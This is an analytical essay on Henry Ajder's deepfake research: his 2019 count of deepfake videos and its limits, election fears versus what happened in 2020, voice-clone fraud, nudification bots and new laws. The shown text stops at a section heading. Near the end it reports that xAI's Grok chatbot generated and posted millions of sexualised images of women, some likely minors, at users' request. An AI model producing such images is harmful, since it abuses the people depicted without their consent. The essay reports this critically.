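# Henry Ajder on deepfake hype and documented harm

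## Who is Henry Ajder, and what did his 2019 count of deepfakes show?

Henry Ajder is a British researcher and adviser who has studied deepfakes since 2018. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Ajder led the first broad count of deepfake videos online, which Ajder, Patrini and colleagues published as *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). At the time, much of the public worry was that fake videos of politicians might swing an election. Ajder thought this worry went well beyond the evidence, and that most of the documented harm fell on women whose faces other people had put into pornography.

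He did the count as head of research analysis at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam start-up that was building software to detect deepfakes and later renamed itself Sensity. He has also led projects at MIT and at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, and he presented a BBC series, *The Future Will Be Synthesised*. He advises organisations including Adobe, Meta, the UK Government and OECD.AI, according to *Henry Ajder*, a profile by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the Cambridge centre where he is an affiliate. SXSW London's *Henry Ajder* also lists Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video presenters. So Ajder worked first for a company that gains when people fear deepfakes, and later with companies that make tools for generating media with AI. Neither tie refutes anything he has said, but his job at Deeptrace matters when interpreting the count.

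The word *deepfake* joins "fake" to "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique. It comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for swapping the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum three months later. The code stayed on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and most amateur deepfakes in 2019 were still made with versions of it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. In The CyberWire's *The ability to fundamentally deceive someone*, a podcast interview from his time at Deeptrace, Ajder said people had also come to use the word for altered lip movements, AI imitations of a particular person's voice, and photographs of people who do not exist.

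That last use is too broad, since a face belonging to nobody cannot misrepresent a real person. The better term is synthetic media, which covers all AI-generated audio, images, video and text, harmful or not. A shallowfake, or cheapfake, is footage made misleading by simple editing or a false caption, without AI. In a well-known example from 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words.

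Ajder makes two claims against the hype, and they need different evidence. The first is that people overstated the risk of a deepfake swinging an election. The second is that most documented harm lay elsewhere, above all in sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. Ajder prefers to call these deepfake image abuse, though the 2019 report used "deepfake pornography". Either claim could be true without the other. For example, women might have suffered nearly all the harm so far even if an election disaster was only a year away.

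Ajder tended to make both claims together. In October 2019, Tech Times quoted him complaining that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" while people forgot about deepfake pornography, "a very real, very current phenomenon" (Tech Times, 2019). In that remark he grouped fraud with the overhyped threats, though he later treated it as a serious harm in its own right.

### How the team found the videos

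Ajder's team collected its numbers between 1 June and 31 July 2019, and searched different kinds of site in different ways:

- For mainstream pornography, the team took the ten sites with the most traffic, typed "deepfake" into each site's own search box and recorded how many videos came back. One site had blocked the keyword, so the team looked by hand. Eight of the ten hosted deepfakes.
- Google searches and links from forums led the team to nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography. Two of these held some videos that might have been shallowfakes. The team could not tell, and counted them.
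- For everything else, the team searched YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. Typing "deepfake" into YouTube brought up many videos *about* deepfakes, so there the team counted only the output of channels and creators that mostly or exclusively published them. Someone then checked each video by hand.

The team also wanted to know who appeared in the videos. It used software to pull names from video titles on five of the dedicated pornography sites and 14 YouTube channels, then looked up each person's gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database.

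The total came to 14,678 videos. Dedicated sites held 13,254 and mainstream pornography sites another 802, so 14,056 videos, or 95.8% of the total, were pornographic. This is the source of the often-quoted 96%. The other 622 videos covered every other use, including political satire. Deeptrace had counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, so the number had grown by 84% in about seven months. Ajder and colleagues described this growth as "almost 100%", which somewhat overstates it.

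Every person the team identified in the pornographic sample was a woman. About 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean K-pop singers. In the YouTube sample, by contrast, 61% of the people were men and 12% were politicians. Giorgio Patrini, Deeptrace's founder and chief executive, told Vice that the YouTube sample held fewer than 500 videos, compared with 7,144 from the pornography sites. If each video featured one person, fewer than 60 showed politicians, and some of those were most likely jokes or satire.

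Four of the five sites dedicated to deepfake pornography displayed view counts, which totaled 134 million. That averages about 18,800 views per video even if those four sites held all 7,144 videos in the sample.

### Gaps in the count

Ajder volunteered some of the limits himself. He told IEEE Spectrum that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had not gone much beyond the English-speaking internet, despite signs of heavy interest in South Korea. The count also excluded audio, still images and anything people shared in private messages. Still images were a large omission. The same report describes DeepNude, an early nudification app (software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude), whose makers claimed 95,464 active users in June 2019. None of the pictures those users made could appear in a tally of videos. The figure of 14,678 is best read as the number of deepfake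 videos an English speaker could find that summer, which may be far below the number that existed.

The 96% figure has a different problem, because the team did not search equally hard for pornographic and non-pornographic deepfakes. On mainstream pornography sites, it counted every video the search returned. On YouTube, it generally counted only videos from channels that specialised in deepfakes, so it would probably have missed a fake of a politician posted once from an ordinary account. Its video sources did not include Facebook or Twitter, where the Pelosi shallowfake went viral.

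If the pornographic total is right, the team would need to have missed about 940 non-pornographic videos, one and a half times as many as it found, for the true pornographic share to be 90%. For the share to be half, it would need to have missed more than 13,000. So the large majority of the deepfakes would still be pornographic even if the count had some fairly serious errors, but the precise figure of 96% does not deserve much weight.

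The finding about women needs care, partly because Wikidata mostly covers people who are already well known, so a private individual in one of these videos would have been hard to classify. This probably exaggerated the share of entertainers and could in principle have hidden some men, although Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had not found a single pornographic deepfake of a man. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, in which 14.1% reported some form of abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images. Men reported more of it overall than women. The survey included ordinary photo editing, so it does not contradict what Ajder's team saw on five websites, but it does count against the report's broader statement that deepfake pornography "exclusively targets and harms women".

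Deeptrace, the company behind the count, stood to benefit if people thought deepfakes were common, because its product was what Ajder described to The CyberWire as "an antivirus for deepfakes". Google News Initiative's *The public face of deepfake detection* records that after the firm became Sensity, Patrini was still citing the 2019 count as the firm's achievement while preparing paid services. Outsiders could not easily repeat the count because the team withheld the names of the sites, understandably not wanting to advertise them. Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, two academics whom IEEE Spectrum consulted, thought the report was a good start but wanted a university-led, peer-reviewed study next.

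This commercial interest gave the company a reason to prefer a high total and a steep growth rate, and describing 84% growth as "almost 100%" fits that interest. But a firm hoping to protect politicians and businesses had less obvious reason to want to find that almost all deepfakes were pornography featuring actresses and singers.

No such university study replaced the figure, and it has since spread widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited the count but described the 12% of people in the YouTube sample who were politicians as "female politicians", although most people in that sample were men and Ajder and colleagues did not break down the politicians by sex. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the 96% in the present tense, more than six years after the team ran its searches. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly also quoted it in January 2026,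 alongside a 2023 study by the company Security Hero that put the pornographic share at 98% of 95,820 videos. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* judged that the evidence supported these numbers, but noted that both came from security companies using similar methods. The newer study is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because similar searches are likely to miss similar material.

In 2021 Ajder used a different statistic, telling Angler (2021), in *Henry Ajder*, that image abuse made up 90–95% of *malicious* uses of synthetic media. By then, he said, tools for harmless face swaps had "really exploded", so a percentage of all deepfakes would have meant something different. A share of malicious uses fits the argument about harm better, but he did not say what data he based the estimate on.

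### Counting videos and measuring harm

Even if the 96% figure was exactly right, it was only a share of videos. A thousand videos that few people watch might do less damage than one that millions see at the wrong moment. In 2019, several experts warned that a single convincing fake posted the night before an election might be enough to change the result. If they were right, one political clip could do more damage than the other 14,000 videos combined, and a count of files would not show it.

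The number of videos also doesn't measure what people come across. Sippy and colleagues asked 1,403 UK adults in mid-2024 which kinds of deepfake they had encountered. About 34% said they had seen deepfakes of politicians, and 19% said they had seen deepfake pornography. Pornography can make up most of the videos while more people remember seeing a fake politician, because political clips spread through news and social media and most of the pornography stays on specialist sites. The survey answers are not fully reliable, though. When the researchers asked about particular political deepfakes, 3.5% of people on average "remembered" ones the researchers had invented, compared with 9.1% for real ones. Seeing a deepfake is also different from being harmed by one, and many of the political ones were presumably jokes.

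Ajder's claim about harm is supported less by the percentage than by how the harm comes about. The political deepfakes people feared had to fool viewers, which was difficult in 2019. Garg told IEEE Spectrum that believing a face swap took a willing suspension of disbelief, which people watching pornography have in plentiful supply. But image abuse can injure the woman shown even if every viewer knows the video is fake. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom Ajder and colleagues quote, said such videos can make it difficult for victims to stay online, feel safe or keep a job. The crude technology of the time therefore hindered political deception but hardly limited image abuse. Ajder's count shows that this abuse involved thousands of videos with a very large audience. It doesn't measure how badly each woman was hurt, or how that harm compares with a damaged election.

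The election claim rests on a lack of known cases, not on the 96%. This is Ajder's best reply to the objection about one well-timed fake, because it is fair to ask anyone who fears that a single video could do enormous damage for an example. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported that Deeptrace had found no known instance of anyone using a deepfake in a disinformation campaign. Ajder told the magazine that the more tangible threat, for the moment, was people invoking deepfakes to dismiss real footage.

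The lack of known cases is stronger evidence where someone would have noticed one. A video generally has to reach many voters to move many voters, and journalists were looking for such videos, so a major case would probably have come to light. A cloned voice in a private chat group might not have. The evidence also ran only up to 2019, while the warnings were mostly about the future, and Ajder took the future risk seriously. He told The CyberWire that talk of one fake video throwing the 2020 election into chaos was sensational, but in the same interview he listed a fake recording of a politician, leaked on the eve of a vote, among the real dangers. He told Croft (2019), in *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket*, that truly indistinguishable deepfakes were not yet here on a large scale, "but they are coming".

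*The State of Deepfakes* contains stronger warnings about politics than its reputation suggests. Patrini promised in the foreword to cut through "some of the hyperbole", then warned a few paragraphs later that without countermeasures the integrity of democracies around the world was at risk. He cited political crises in Gabon and Malaysia as evidence, though analysts had found no signs in either country that the disputed video was fake. The report's five conclusions include both the prevalence of pornography and the claim that awareness of deepfakes was already "destabilizing political processes". In covering the report, Vice led with the pornography and mocked the panic over elections, while DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) opened by reporting that deepfakes were causing real political crises.

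## What did he say about deepfakes and the 2020 US election, and what happened?

On 13 June 2019, three months before Ajder's team published its count, the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, warned that deepfakes had "the capacity to disrupt entire campaigns, including that for the Presidency" (hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019). He imagined a foreign state releasing a fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe. He wanted social media companies to write their rules immediately rather than in 2021, after deepfakes had "polluted the 2020 elections".

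Danielle Citron, the law professor whom Ajder's report quotes on image abuse, described the danger more exactly in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019). She asked the committee to imagine a deepfake appearing the night before the vote that showed a candidate in a tight race doing something shocking. Even if someone exposed it within days, the result would stand because, she wrote, "elections cannot be undone."

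Such a deepfake would only have to be believed for a day, in a race close enough for a few votes to matter. Schiff added that people may keep the bad impression a video gave them even after they accept that it is fake.

Ajder's own report included a similar warning from Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, who told Ajder and colleagues it was "only a matter of time" before someone used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election. Scharre gave no date and predicted only an attempt, so a 2020 election without one could not prove him wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) made a riskier prediction, that within "months, not years" it might be impossible to tell real videos from fake ones.

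### Ajder's position before the election

Ajder accepted part of this. In October 2019, he told MIT Technology Review that deepfakes posed a political risk when people took them as real, but that the dismissal of real footage was the more tangible threat. He also complained that "hype and rather sensational coverage" had overshadowed the cases where deepfakes had already had an impact.

Hype about deepfakes was widespread. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects eleven warnings, including one from Senator Marco Rubio, who said that threatening the United States had once required aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons but now required only a realistic fake video. The New Atlantis cites a 2019 New York Times opinion piece whose headline said that we could no longer believe what we see.

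In December 2019, Ajder again called some of the discussion "quite sensational", in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019). Some US legislators wanted to ban certain deepfakes before elections, but he thought existing laws, perhaps with amendments, already covered much of the harm.

Little of what he said about the election during 2020 is easy to find, though in 2022 he returned to the election deepfake that never appeared. He therefore deserves credit for reading the 2019 evidence well, and somewhat less for forecasting. The security firm Nisos made a plainer forecast about a year before the vote, saying it did not expect deepfakes to be widely used in disinformation campaigns, including in the 2020 election. Meneses calls this "a clear minority opinion", but several disinformation specialists held similar views. In Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019),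 Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analysed Russian disinformation for the Senate, said well-funded campaigns stole or repurposed divisive material because faking it was "not efficient".

### The liar's dividend

Citron and another law professor, Robert Chesney, used the term "liar's dividend" for the threat Ajder put first. It is the advantage a liar gains when people know fakes exist and so doubt genuine evidence. A politician filmed taking a bribe can call the video a deepfake without needing any software. Citron pointed out that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. If she was right, the sensational coverage, besides distracting people, made this excuse more believable. Some of Deeptrace's own publicity presumably had the same effect on the excuse.

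Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil already feared that a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

Ajder and colleagues based their case on the crises in Gabon and Malaysia, where analysts had found no sign of manipulation in either disputed video:

- **Gabon.** President Ali Bongo disappeared from public view for several months in 2018. The government said he had suffered a stroke, then released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and many people, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, declared it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the president's appearance in the video as proof that something was wrong with him. The coup failed.
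- **Malaysia.** In June 2019 a sex tape circulated that allegedly showed Azmin Ali, the economic affairs minister, with a male aide to a rival minister. Sex between men is illegal in Malaysia. The aide said the video was real, and police arrested him. Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, said it was a deepfake meant to end his career.

Both cases are less clear than people often suggest. In Gabon, no liar escaped the consequences of a genuine recording. Bongo really had been seriously ill, and soldiers who believed the video was real could still have concluded that he was unfit to govern. Talk of deepfakes probably fed the suspicion, but it's hard to say that it caused the coup attempt, or even that the attempt would have gone differently without it. Malaysia looks more like the liar's dividend, but only if the tape was genuine and showed Azmin, and failing to find manipulation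 doesn't prove either.

Better evidence came later. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report several studies of what happens when politicians falsely call a real scandal fake. The lie won back some public support across the political spectrum. However, people believed it less when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report. So the dividend exists, but as of 2024 it was weaker for video, the kind of evidence Ajder was talking about.

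### What happened in 2020

The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi from May 2019 was a better guide to the campaign than any deepfake. It drew 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours, and commenters called her "drunk". Its maker used her real face and voice, and only had to make her sound the way her opponents were ready to believe she sounded. Software built to catch deepfakes would have been no use against it, as the researcher Britt Paris told MIT Technology Review, so journalists had to debunk it. Schiff cited the video at his hearing as a preview of 2020, while acknowledging that nobody had used AI to make it. He was right about how fast a doctored video could spread, but the video also suggested that forgers might not bother with deepfakes.

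A month before the vote, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) found few examples. The most notable was a clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump tweeted. Lindsay Gorman of the Alliance for Securing Democracy said its maker had used deep learning and that she would call it a deepfake, but it is difficult to imagine it costing Biden the election. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in visual misinformation, compared deepfakes to a bazooka and simple video editing to a slingshot, and said "the slingshot works". He also told NPR that people were already using deepfakes as a weapon by making pornography of women without their consent, which is close to what Ajder had been saying for a year.

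The most polished political deepfakes of the campaign were adverts that were openly fake. The advocacy group RepresentUs released two, in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un said they had no need to interfere because Americans were damaging their democracy themselves.

Cruder deception was widespread. TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable* describes a clip that appeared to show Biden asleep during a television interview. Someone had put his face over the singer Harry Belafonte's in footage from 2011, and a White House aide tweeted the result. Another viral video supposedly showed Biden wearing a hidden wire on the debate stage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) identified the "wire" as a crease in his shirt and concluded that deepfakes had not influenced the election.

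One malicious use of AI mattered somewhat more. A 64-page dossier alleging corrupt ties between Biden's son Hunter and China spread widely on the American right that autumn. Its supposed lead author, a Swiss intelligence professional called Martin Aspen, did not exist, and his profile photograph was AI-generated. Schick, in *The deepfake person behind a deluge of political conspiracy theories*, calls the picture a deepfake, though it showed no real person. The allegations presumably persuaded readers more than the photograph did.

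Some deepfakes may have escaped notice. Meneses thinks it very likely that platforms blocked several before anyone saw them. David Doermann, who used to run the Pentagon's research programme on detecting manipulated media, told NPR that local races were more vulnerable, because people would quickly debunk a fake of a national candidate. Still, nobody has found a deepfake that reached nearly enough people to change the presidential result.

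This outcome strongly supports Ajder over the people who expected deepfakes to swamp the campaign, but it supports him much less over Citron. Even if the chance of a decisive last-minute deepfake had been one in ten, there most likely wouldn't have been one.

### Did the warnings work?

There are two main explanations for the scarcity of deepfakes in the 2020 election. One is that they were too difficult to make, or not worth the trouble. The other is that the warnings prevented them, in which case the alarm that Ajder criticised did some good.

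Making a convincing deepfake in 2020 took skill and money. Matt Turek, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told NPR that nobody could download an app, type in a script and get a video of a chosen person reading it. In Biometric Update's *NATO gets soothing message about deepfakes*, Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, put the price of a deepfake campaign at "tens of thousands of dollars".

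But that is a trivial sum for a government or a presidential campaign, and advertisers were already paying for good results. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that in August the streaming service Hulu ran an advert with the faces of three sports stars on body doubles, using footage of the athletes captured over Zoom. So I doubt cost alone kept well-funded forgers away. Hwang's other point, that ordinary influence campaigns were cheaper, seems stronger. A deepfake also brought extra risks, including leaving clues to who had made it, and there was little reason to accept them when something as simple as a shirt crease would do.

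Paul Barrett of New York University had put deepfakes first in a 2019 list of disinformation predictions for the election. In a review that WIRED published two weeks after the vote, he suggested that the warnings "may have worked" by convincing would-be forgers that others would quickly expose them. Meneses concedes that the warnings were apparently exaggerated, but argues that the exaggeration led Facebook and Twitter to introduce rules against deceptive synthetic media in early 2020, led California and Texas to pass laws, and made the public more wary.

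This is possible, but the evidence is mostly that the warnings came first and the deepfakes didn't follow. Meneses doesn't identify anyone who planned a deepfake and gave up. The defences also had large gaps. The winning entry in Facebook's deepfake detection competition missed more than a third of the deepfakes, and a Californian law was unlikely to deter a forger in St Petersburg. If warnings had been the main obstacle, malicious deepfakes should have been more common in countries where there were fewer warnings. But the foreign cases Meneses found from the two years before the election were "isolated or even anecdotal", although fewer people may have been looking for them there.

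The two explanations are compatible, since even a modest risk of exposure could have put forgers off deepfakes when they had an easier alternative. The alternative seems to explain more, because forgers had little reason to use deepfakes even before anyone tried to deter them.

### Do deepfakes deceive better than other lies?

That conclusion depends on lies that are easier to produce working about as well as deepfakes. Three political scientists tested this in the autumn of 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic nomination, and worked with industry partners to turn the impersonator's performances into deepfakes of Warren in invented scandals.

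Each participant scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Depending on the group, the feed also contained a fake scandal (as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or an obvious comedy skit), a real attack advert, or nothing extra. The deepfake video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% of its listeners and the text 42% of its readers, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In a 2021 draft, which Nieman Lab covered, the figures were 47%, 48% and 43%, with 30% for the skit. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), the final paper, kept the conclusion that deepfakes are about as credible as false text or audio.

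The same people then tried to tell real clips from deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% spotted a fake Hillary Clinton making a mild point about tax, while 89% spotted a fake Donald Trump announcing his resignation. People may be less likely to believe a video the more shocking it is, which is a problem for Citron's scenario because it depends on a candidate doing something shocking.

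Participants also rejected genuine footage when it embarrassed their own side. Half of Republicans, but only 20% of Democrats, accepted a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. This fits Ajder's worry about real footage, but the researchers had told participants to look for fakes, and partisans were dismissing unwelcome evidence long before deepfakes existed.

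The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether deepfakes do more *damage* than other lies. In the 2021 draft, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren about 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no fake, and about 3 points lower than people who read the same story as text. The 3-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), which is a poor basis for concluding there was no difference.

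Later experiments give more reason for concern. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos of scandals substantially harmed politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, reports on a study led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam. It found that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. In 2019, Schiff had said much the same about lingering impressions. Ajder was right that no deepfake had yet done such damage to a presidential candidate on a scale that mattered, but these results make it harder to assume that one couldn't.

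## What harm from image abuse and fraud has been documented?

Ajder's early argument was that people were worrying about elections and fraud when the real harm came from image abuse. In October 2019 he counted fraud among the overdiscussed threats, in a remark that Tech Times quoted from the BBC's *Deepfake videos 'double in nine months'*. The full version adds the words "and a near-term threat", so he was partly complaining about timing. People expected fraud soon, but image abuse was already happening.

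His 2019 report presented fraud as a more serious problem than that remark did. One of its five conclusions was that deepfakes were giving cybercriminals "new sophisticated capabilities". But the evidence was thin, and the best-known example was a single phone call.

### Fraud by cloned voice and fake video call

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, including the accent. The caller asked him to wire $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary, and he did. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the thieves had used voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice. Ajder and colleagues included the case but noted that nobody had released a recording or any other proof that the voice was synthetic. A good human mimic would also explain the call. The insurer, which covered the loss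 under a fraud policy, made the story public, according to Croft.

Ajder repeated the caveat in December 2019, when he told the European Science-Media Hub that a similar case reported by the security firm Symantec also lacked concrete evidence. Others dropped the caveat, including the accountants' professional body ICAEW, whose *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025) presents the energy firm's story as established fact. Ajder's own wording also became looser. His report in 2019 mentioned "several reported cases", but he told TechInformed (2024) that "we saw extensive cases of this in 2019", though often without public evidence. He may have known of other cases privately, but outsiders can't check them.

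His forecast from December 2019 has held up better. He expected voice fraud to spread as the tools got easier to use, and said impersonation could extend to live video calls. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported. This case is much better supported than the 2019 one because Arup itself confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, according to the University of Hong Kong's *UK engineering firm Arup falls victim to £20m deepfake scam*.

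Ajder's advice to firms that year was mostly ordinary fraud prevention. He told TechInformed that they should use several points of contact, have more than one person check a large transfer, and make sure staff know that this kind of fraud exists. He did not think they could rely on detection software, because no tool "gets it right every time". The Arup case supports this advice, since the employee discovered the fraud by checking with the company, and the same check before the first transfer would probably have prevented it.

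Two spectacular cases are weak evidence of how common such fraud is. The best official number comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime. The FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million of losses in 2025 to AI. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported lost to all internet crime. The average loss per AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

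iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that the FBI counted complaints that referenced AI. A scam in which a chatbot wrote the messages could presumably qualify, even if it involved no deepfake. About $632 million of the $893 million in losses came from investment scams. But a victim who never realised that a voice was cloned would not mention AI, and the FBI says its total may be too low. The total could therefore be above or below the true cost of deepfake fraud in these complaints. It also can't be compared with a 2024 figure, because the FBI did not track the category that year, according to PPC Land.

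Industry figures are often more dramatic. Deepfake fraud cases rose by almost 1,000 per cent in 2025, according to research cited by Batey (2026) in *Donald Trump tops list of most 'Deepfaked Celebrities'*. This growth rate doesn't measure how much money people lost, and a rise from ten cases to 110 would give about the same percentage. The FBI figure is flawed, but it does total the losses that individual people reported.

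Dollar losses are a poor way to compare fraud with image abuse, because a victim who never pays anything can still be badly hurt. In 2025, the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, usually to get money or more images. Victims who gave their age reported losing about $44 million, or 0.2% of all losses. Those under 20 filed 11,316 reports and lost only $1.3 million. Many of these cases involve real images, but the same problem applies to deepfakes.

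### The Telegram bot

The 2019 count had left out still images. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) investigated a nudification bot on the messaging app Telegram. The bot was free, ran on a phone and required no technical skill. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared 104,852 of its fake nudes in two linked channels, nearly triple the total three months earlier.

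The figure of "approximately 104,852 women" in the study's summary is a count of pictures, so the number of women in the channels was lower if some appeared more than once. However, nobody knew how many images users had kept or shared privately, and the researchers thought the true number of victims was likely much higher. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* reported over 680,000 women, a figure also attributed to researchers. That number does not appear in the published study, so the count of public images is safer to use.

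The finding that 70% of targets were private individuals also calls for caution, because it comes from a poll that asked the bot's users whom they wanted to target. Only 16% chose celebrities. Users of such a bot are not ideal sources, but Ajder's team also looked through the shared images and found that most seemed to show private individuals, often in photos from social media. A "limited number" of the images appeared to show underage girls.

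The celebrity videos of 2019 took some programming skill and a powerful computer to make, while the bot let anyone target a classmate or an ex-girlfriend. The researchers also described how someone could use the pictures for blackmail or public shaming, though they could not tell how often this was happening.

Ajder told UnHerd that the discovery was "disturbing, yet sadly unsurprising". He had asked Telegram to take the bot down but received no reply, and the bot was still running when UnHerd published its article. Italy's data protection authority then opened an investigation into Telegram, according to *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), Sensity's summary of the study.

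### Ajder's case for friction

In a 2021 interview with Jezebel, Ajder said he had stopped using the term "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" seems to imply consent and obscures the fact that the practice is a form of sexual harassment.

He was less careful with numbers. He cited no source for "the millions of women being targeted right now", a figure far higher than his own study had found, or for the 90–95% share of malicious uses that he gave Angler that year.

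Ajder wanted to make abusive tools harder to reach, which he called adding friction. Most people who would use a tool that is one tap away won't go looking for it on the dark web. He thought it was nearly impossible to get rid of the tools entirely, because people could copy the code and would replace any site that closed. He also opposed banning the underlying technology, which has many harmless uses. Instead, he wanted app stores and hosting companies to remove abusive tools, and internet providers to consider blocking the ones that remained. He also wanted criminal laws, so that the state would prosecute offenders and victims would not have to pay for a lawsuit. He admitted that the law was no "silver bullet", because offenders are often anonymous or abroad.

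Ajder told Angler that awareness campaigns were a "double-edged sword" because they might introduce new users to the tools. His 2019 report described how this had happened with an early nudification app. After a journalist exposed the app, so many people tried to download it that its website went offline within a day. The makers then withdrew it, but copies kept circulating.

Publicity can also help take a site offline, though. In 2021 Ajder found a website that put any face into a pornographic video, and he alerted the journalist Karen Hao. The site disappeared the day after her article came out. Ajder referred to it only as "Y", a sensible compromise that lets reporters put pressure on a site without telling readers where to find it.

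### How image abuse has grown

Several later figures suggest a much larger audience than the bot's roughly 100,000 channel members in 2020:

- By 2023, the ten biggest sites for explicit deepfakes drew over 34 million visitors a month, according to New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*.
- In October 2024, WIRED found at least 50 Telegram bots that claimed to make explicit images or videos of real people, with over 4 million monthly users combined. Ajder called this an "orders-of-magnitude increase", VICE reported.
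- In October 2025, ten leading nudification sites received more than 10 million visits, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator.

These numbers do not form a single trend, because they cover different services and one person can use several bots or visit a site many times. Still, they make it hard to believe that the problem is shrinking.

Companies have not really tried friction, so it is too early to say that it has failed. Indicator found that many technology firms still provided services to the nudification sites, often making money from them. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis traced the backup websites, payment routes and image-generation suppliers that keep the business going when one bot disappears. This suggests that removing bots one at a time won't do much, and that targeting their shared suppliers would work better.

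Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, showed what can happen when a mainstream product makes image abuse much easier. Around New Year 2026, users began asking it to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that there were just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children.

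The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes about 3 million images as non-consensual and says 23,000 of them likely depicted minors. Calling the images non-consensual goes further than the newspaper did, since a sexualised image could show a consenting user or someone who doesn't exist. Even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real women who had not agreed, Grok would have produced more of these images in nine days than the Telegram channels had collected by July 2020.

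X limited the image feature to paying users on 9 January, but those users could still use it to undress people in images, according to Futurism. Musk dismissed the criticism as an "excuse for censorship", according to *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Later in 2026, Ajder said in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that Grok and X had made some changes but were still not up to "the standard of the other mainstream tools". This comparison fits his argument about friction, since other companies' tools can also be misused but most of the companies at least try to stop it.

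None of these figures measures how many people have been victims. The survey usually cited, in which 14.1% of respondents reported abuse, dates from 2019, before today's generative tools. New America gives its sample size as 864, but that is almost certainly the number of people who reported abuse, since it is 14.1% of 6,109, the sample size that Sippy and colleagues give. New America also notes that the sample was not representative. The survey therefore can't support an estimate for 2026.

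The effects of the abuse on individual children are better documented. In Spain, a court put teenagers on probation in July 2024 for making fake nudes of female classmates, who reportedly had anxiety attacks and feared being blamed if they came forward. Girls in South Korea described similar anguish, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute article that Biometric Update covered. The blackmail that Ajder's team described in 2020 has also happened. In late 2025, someone tried to extort a British secondary school using AI-generated abuse images of its pupils. Jarvis reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, classified 150 images in the case.

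### New laws in the US and EU

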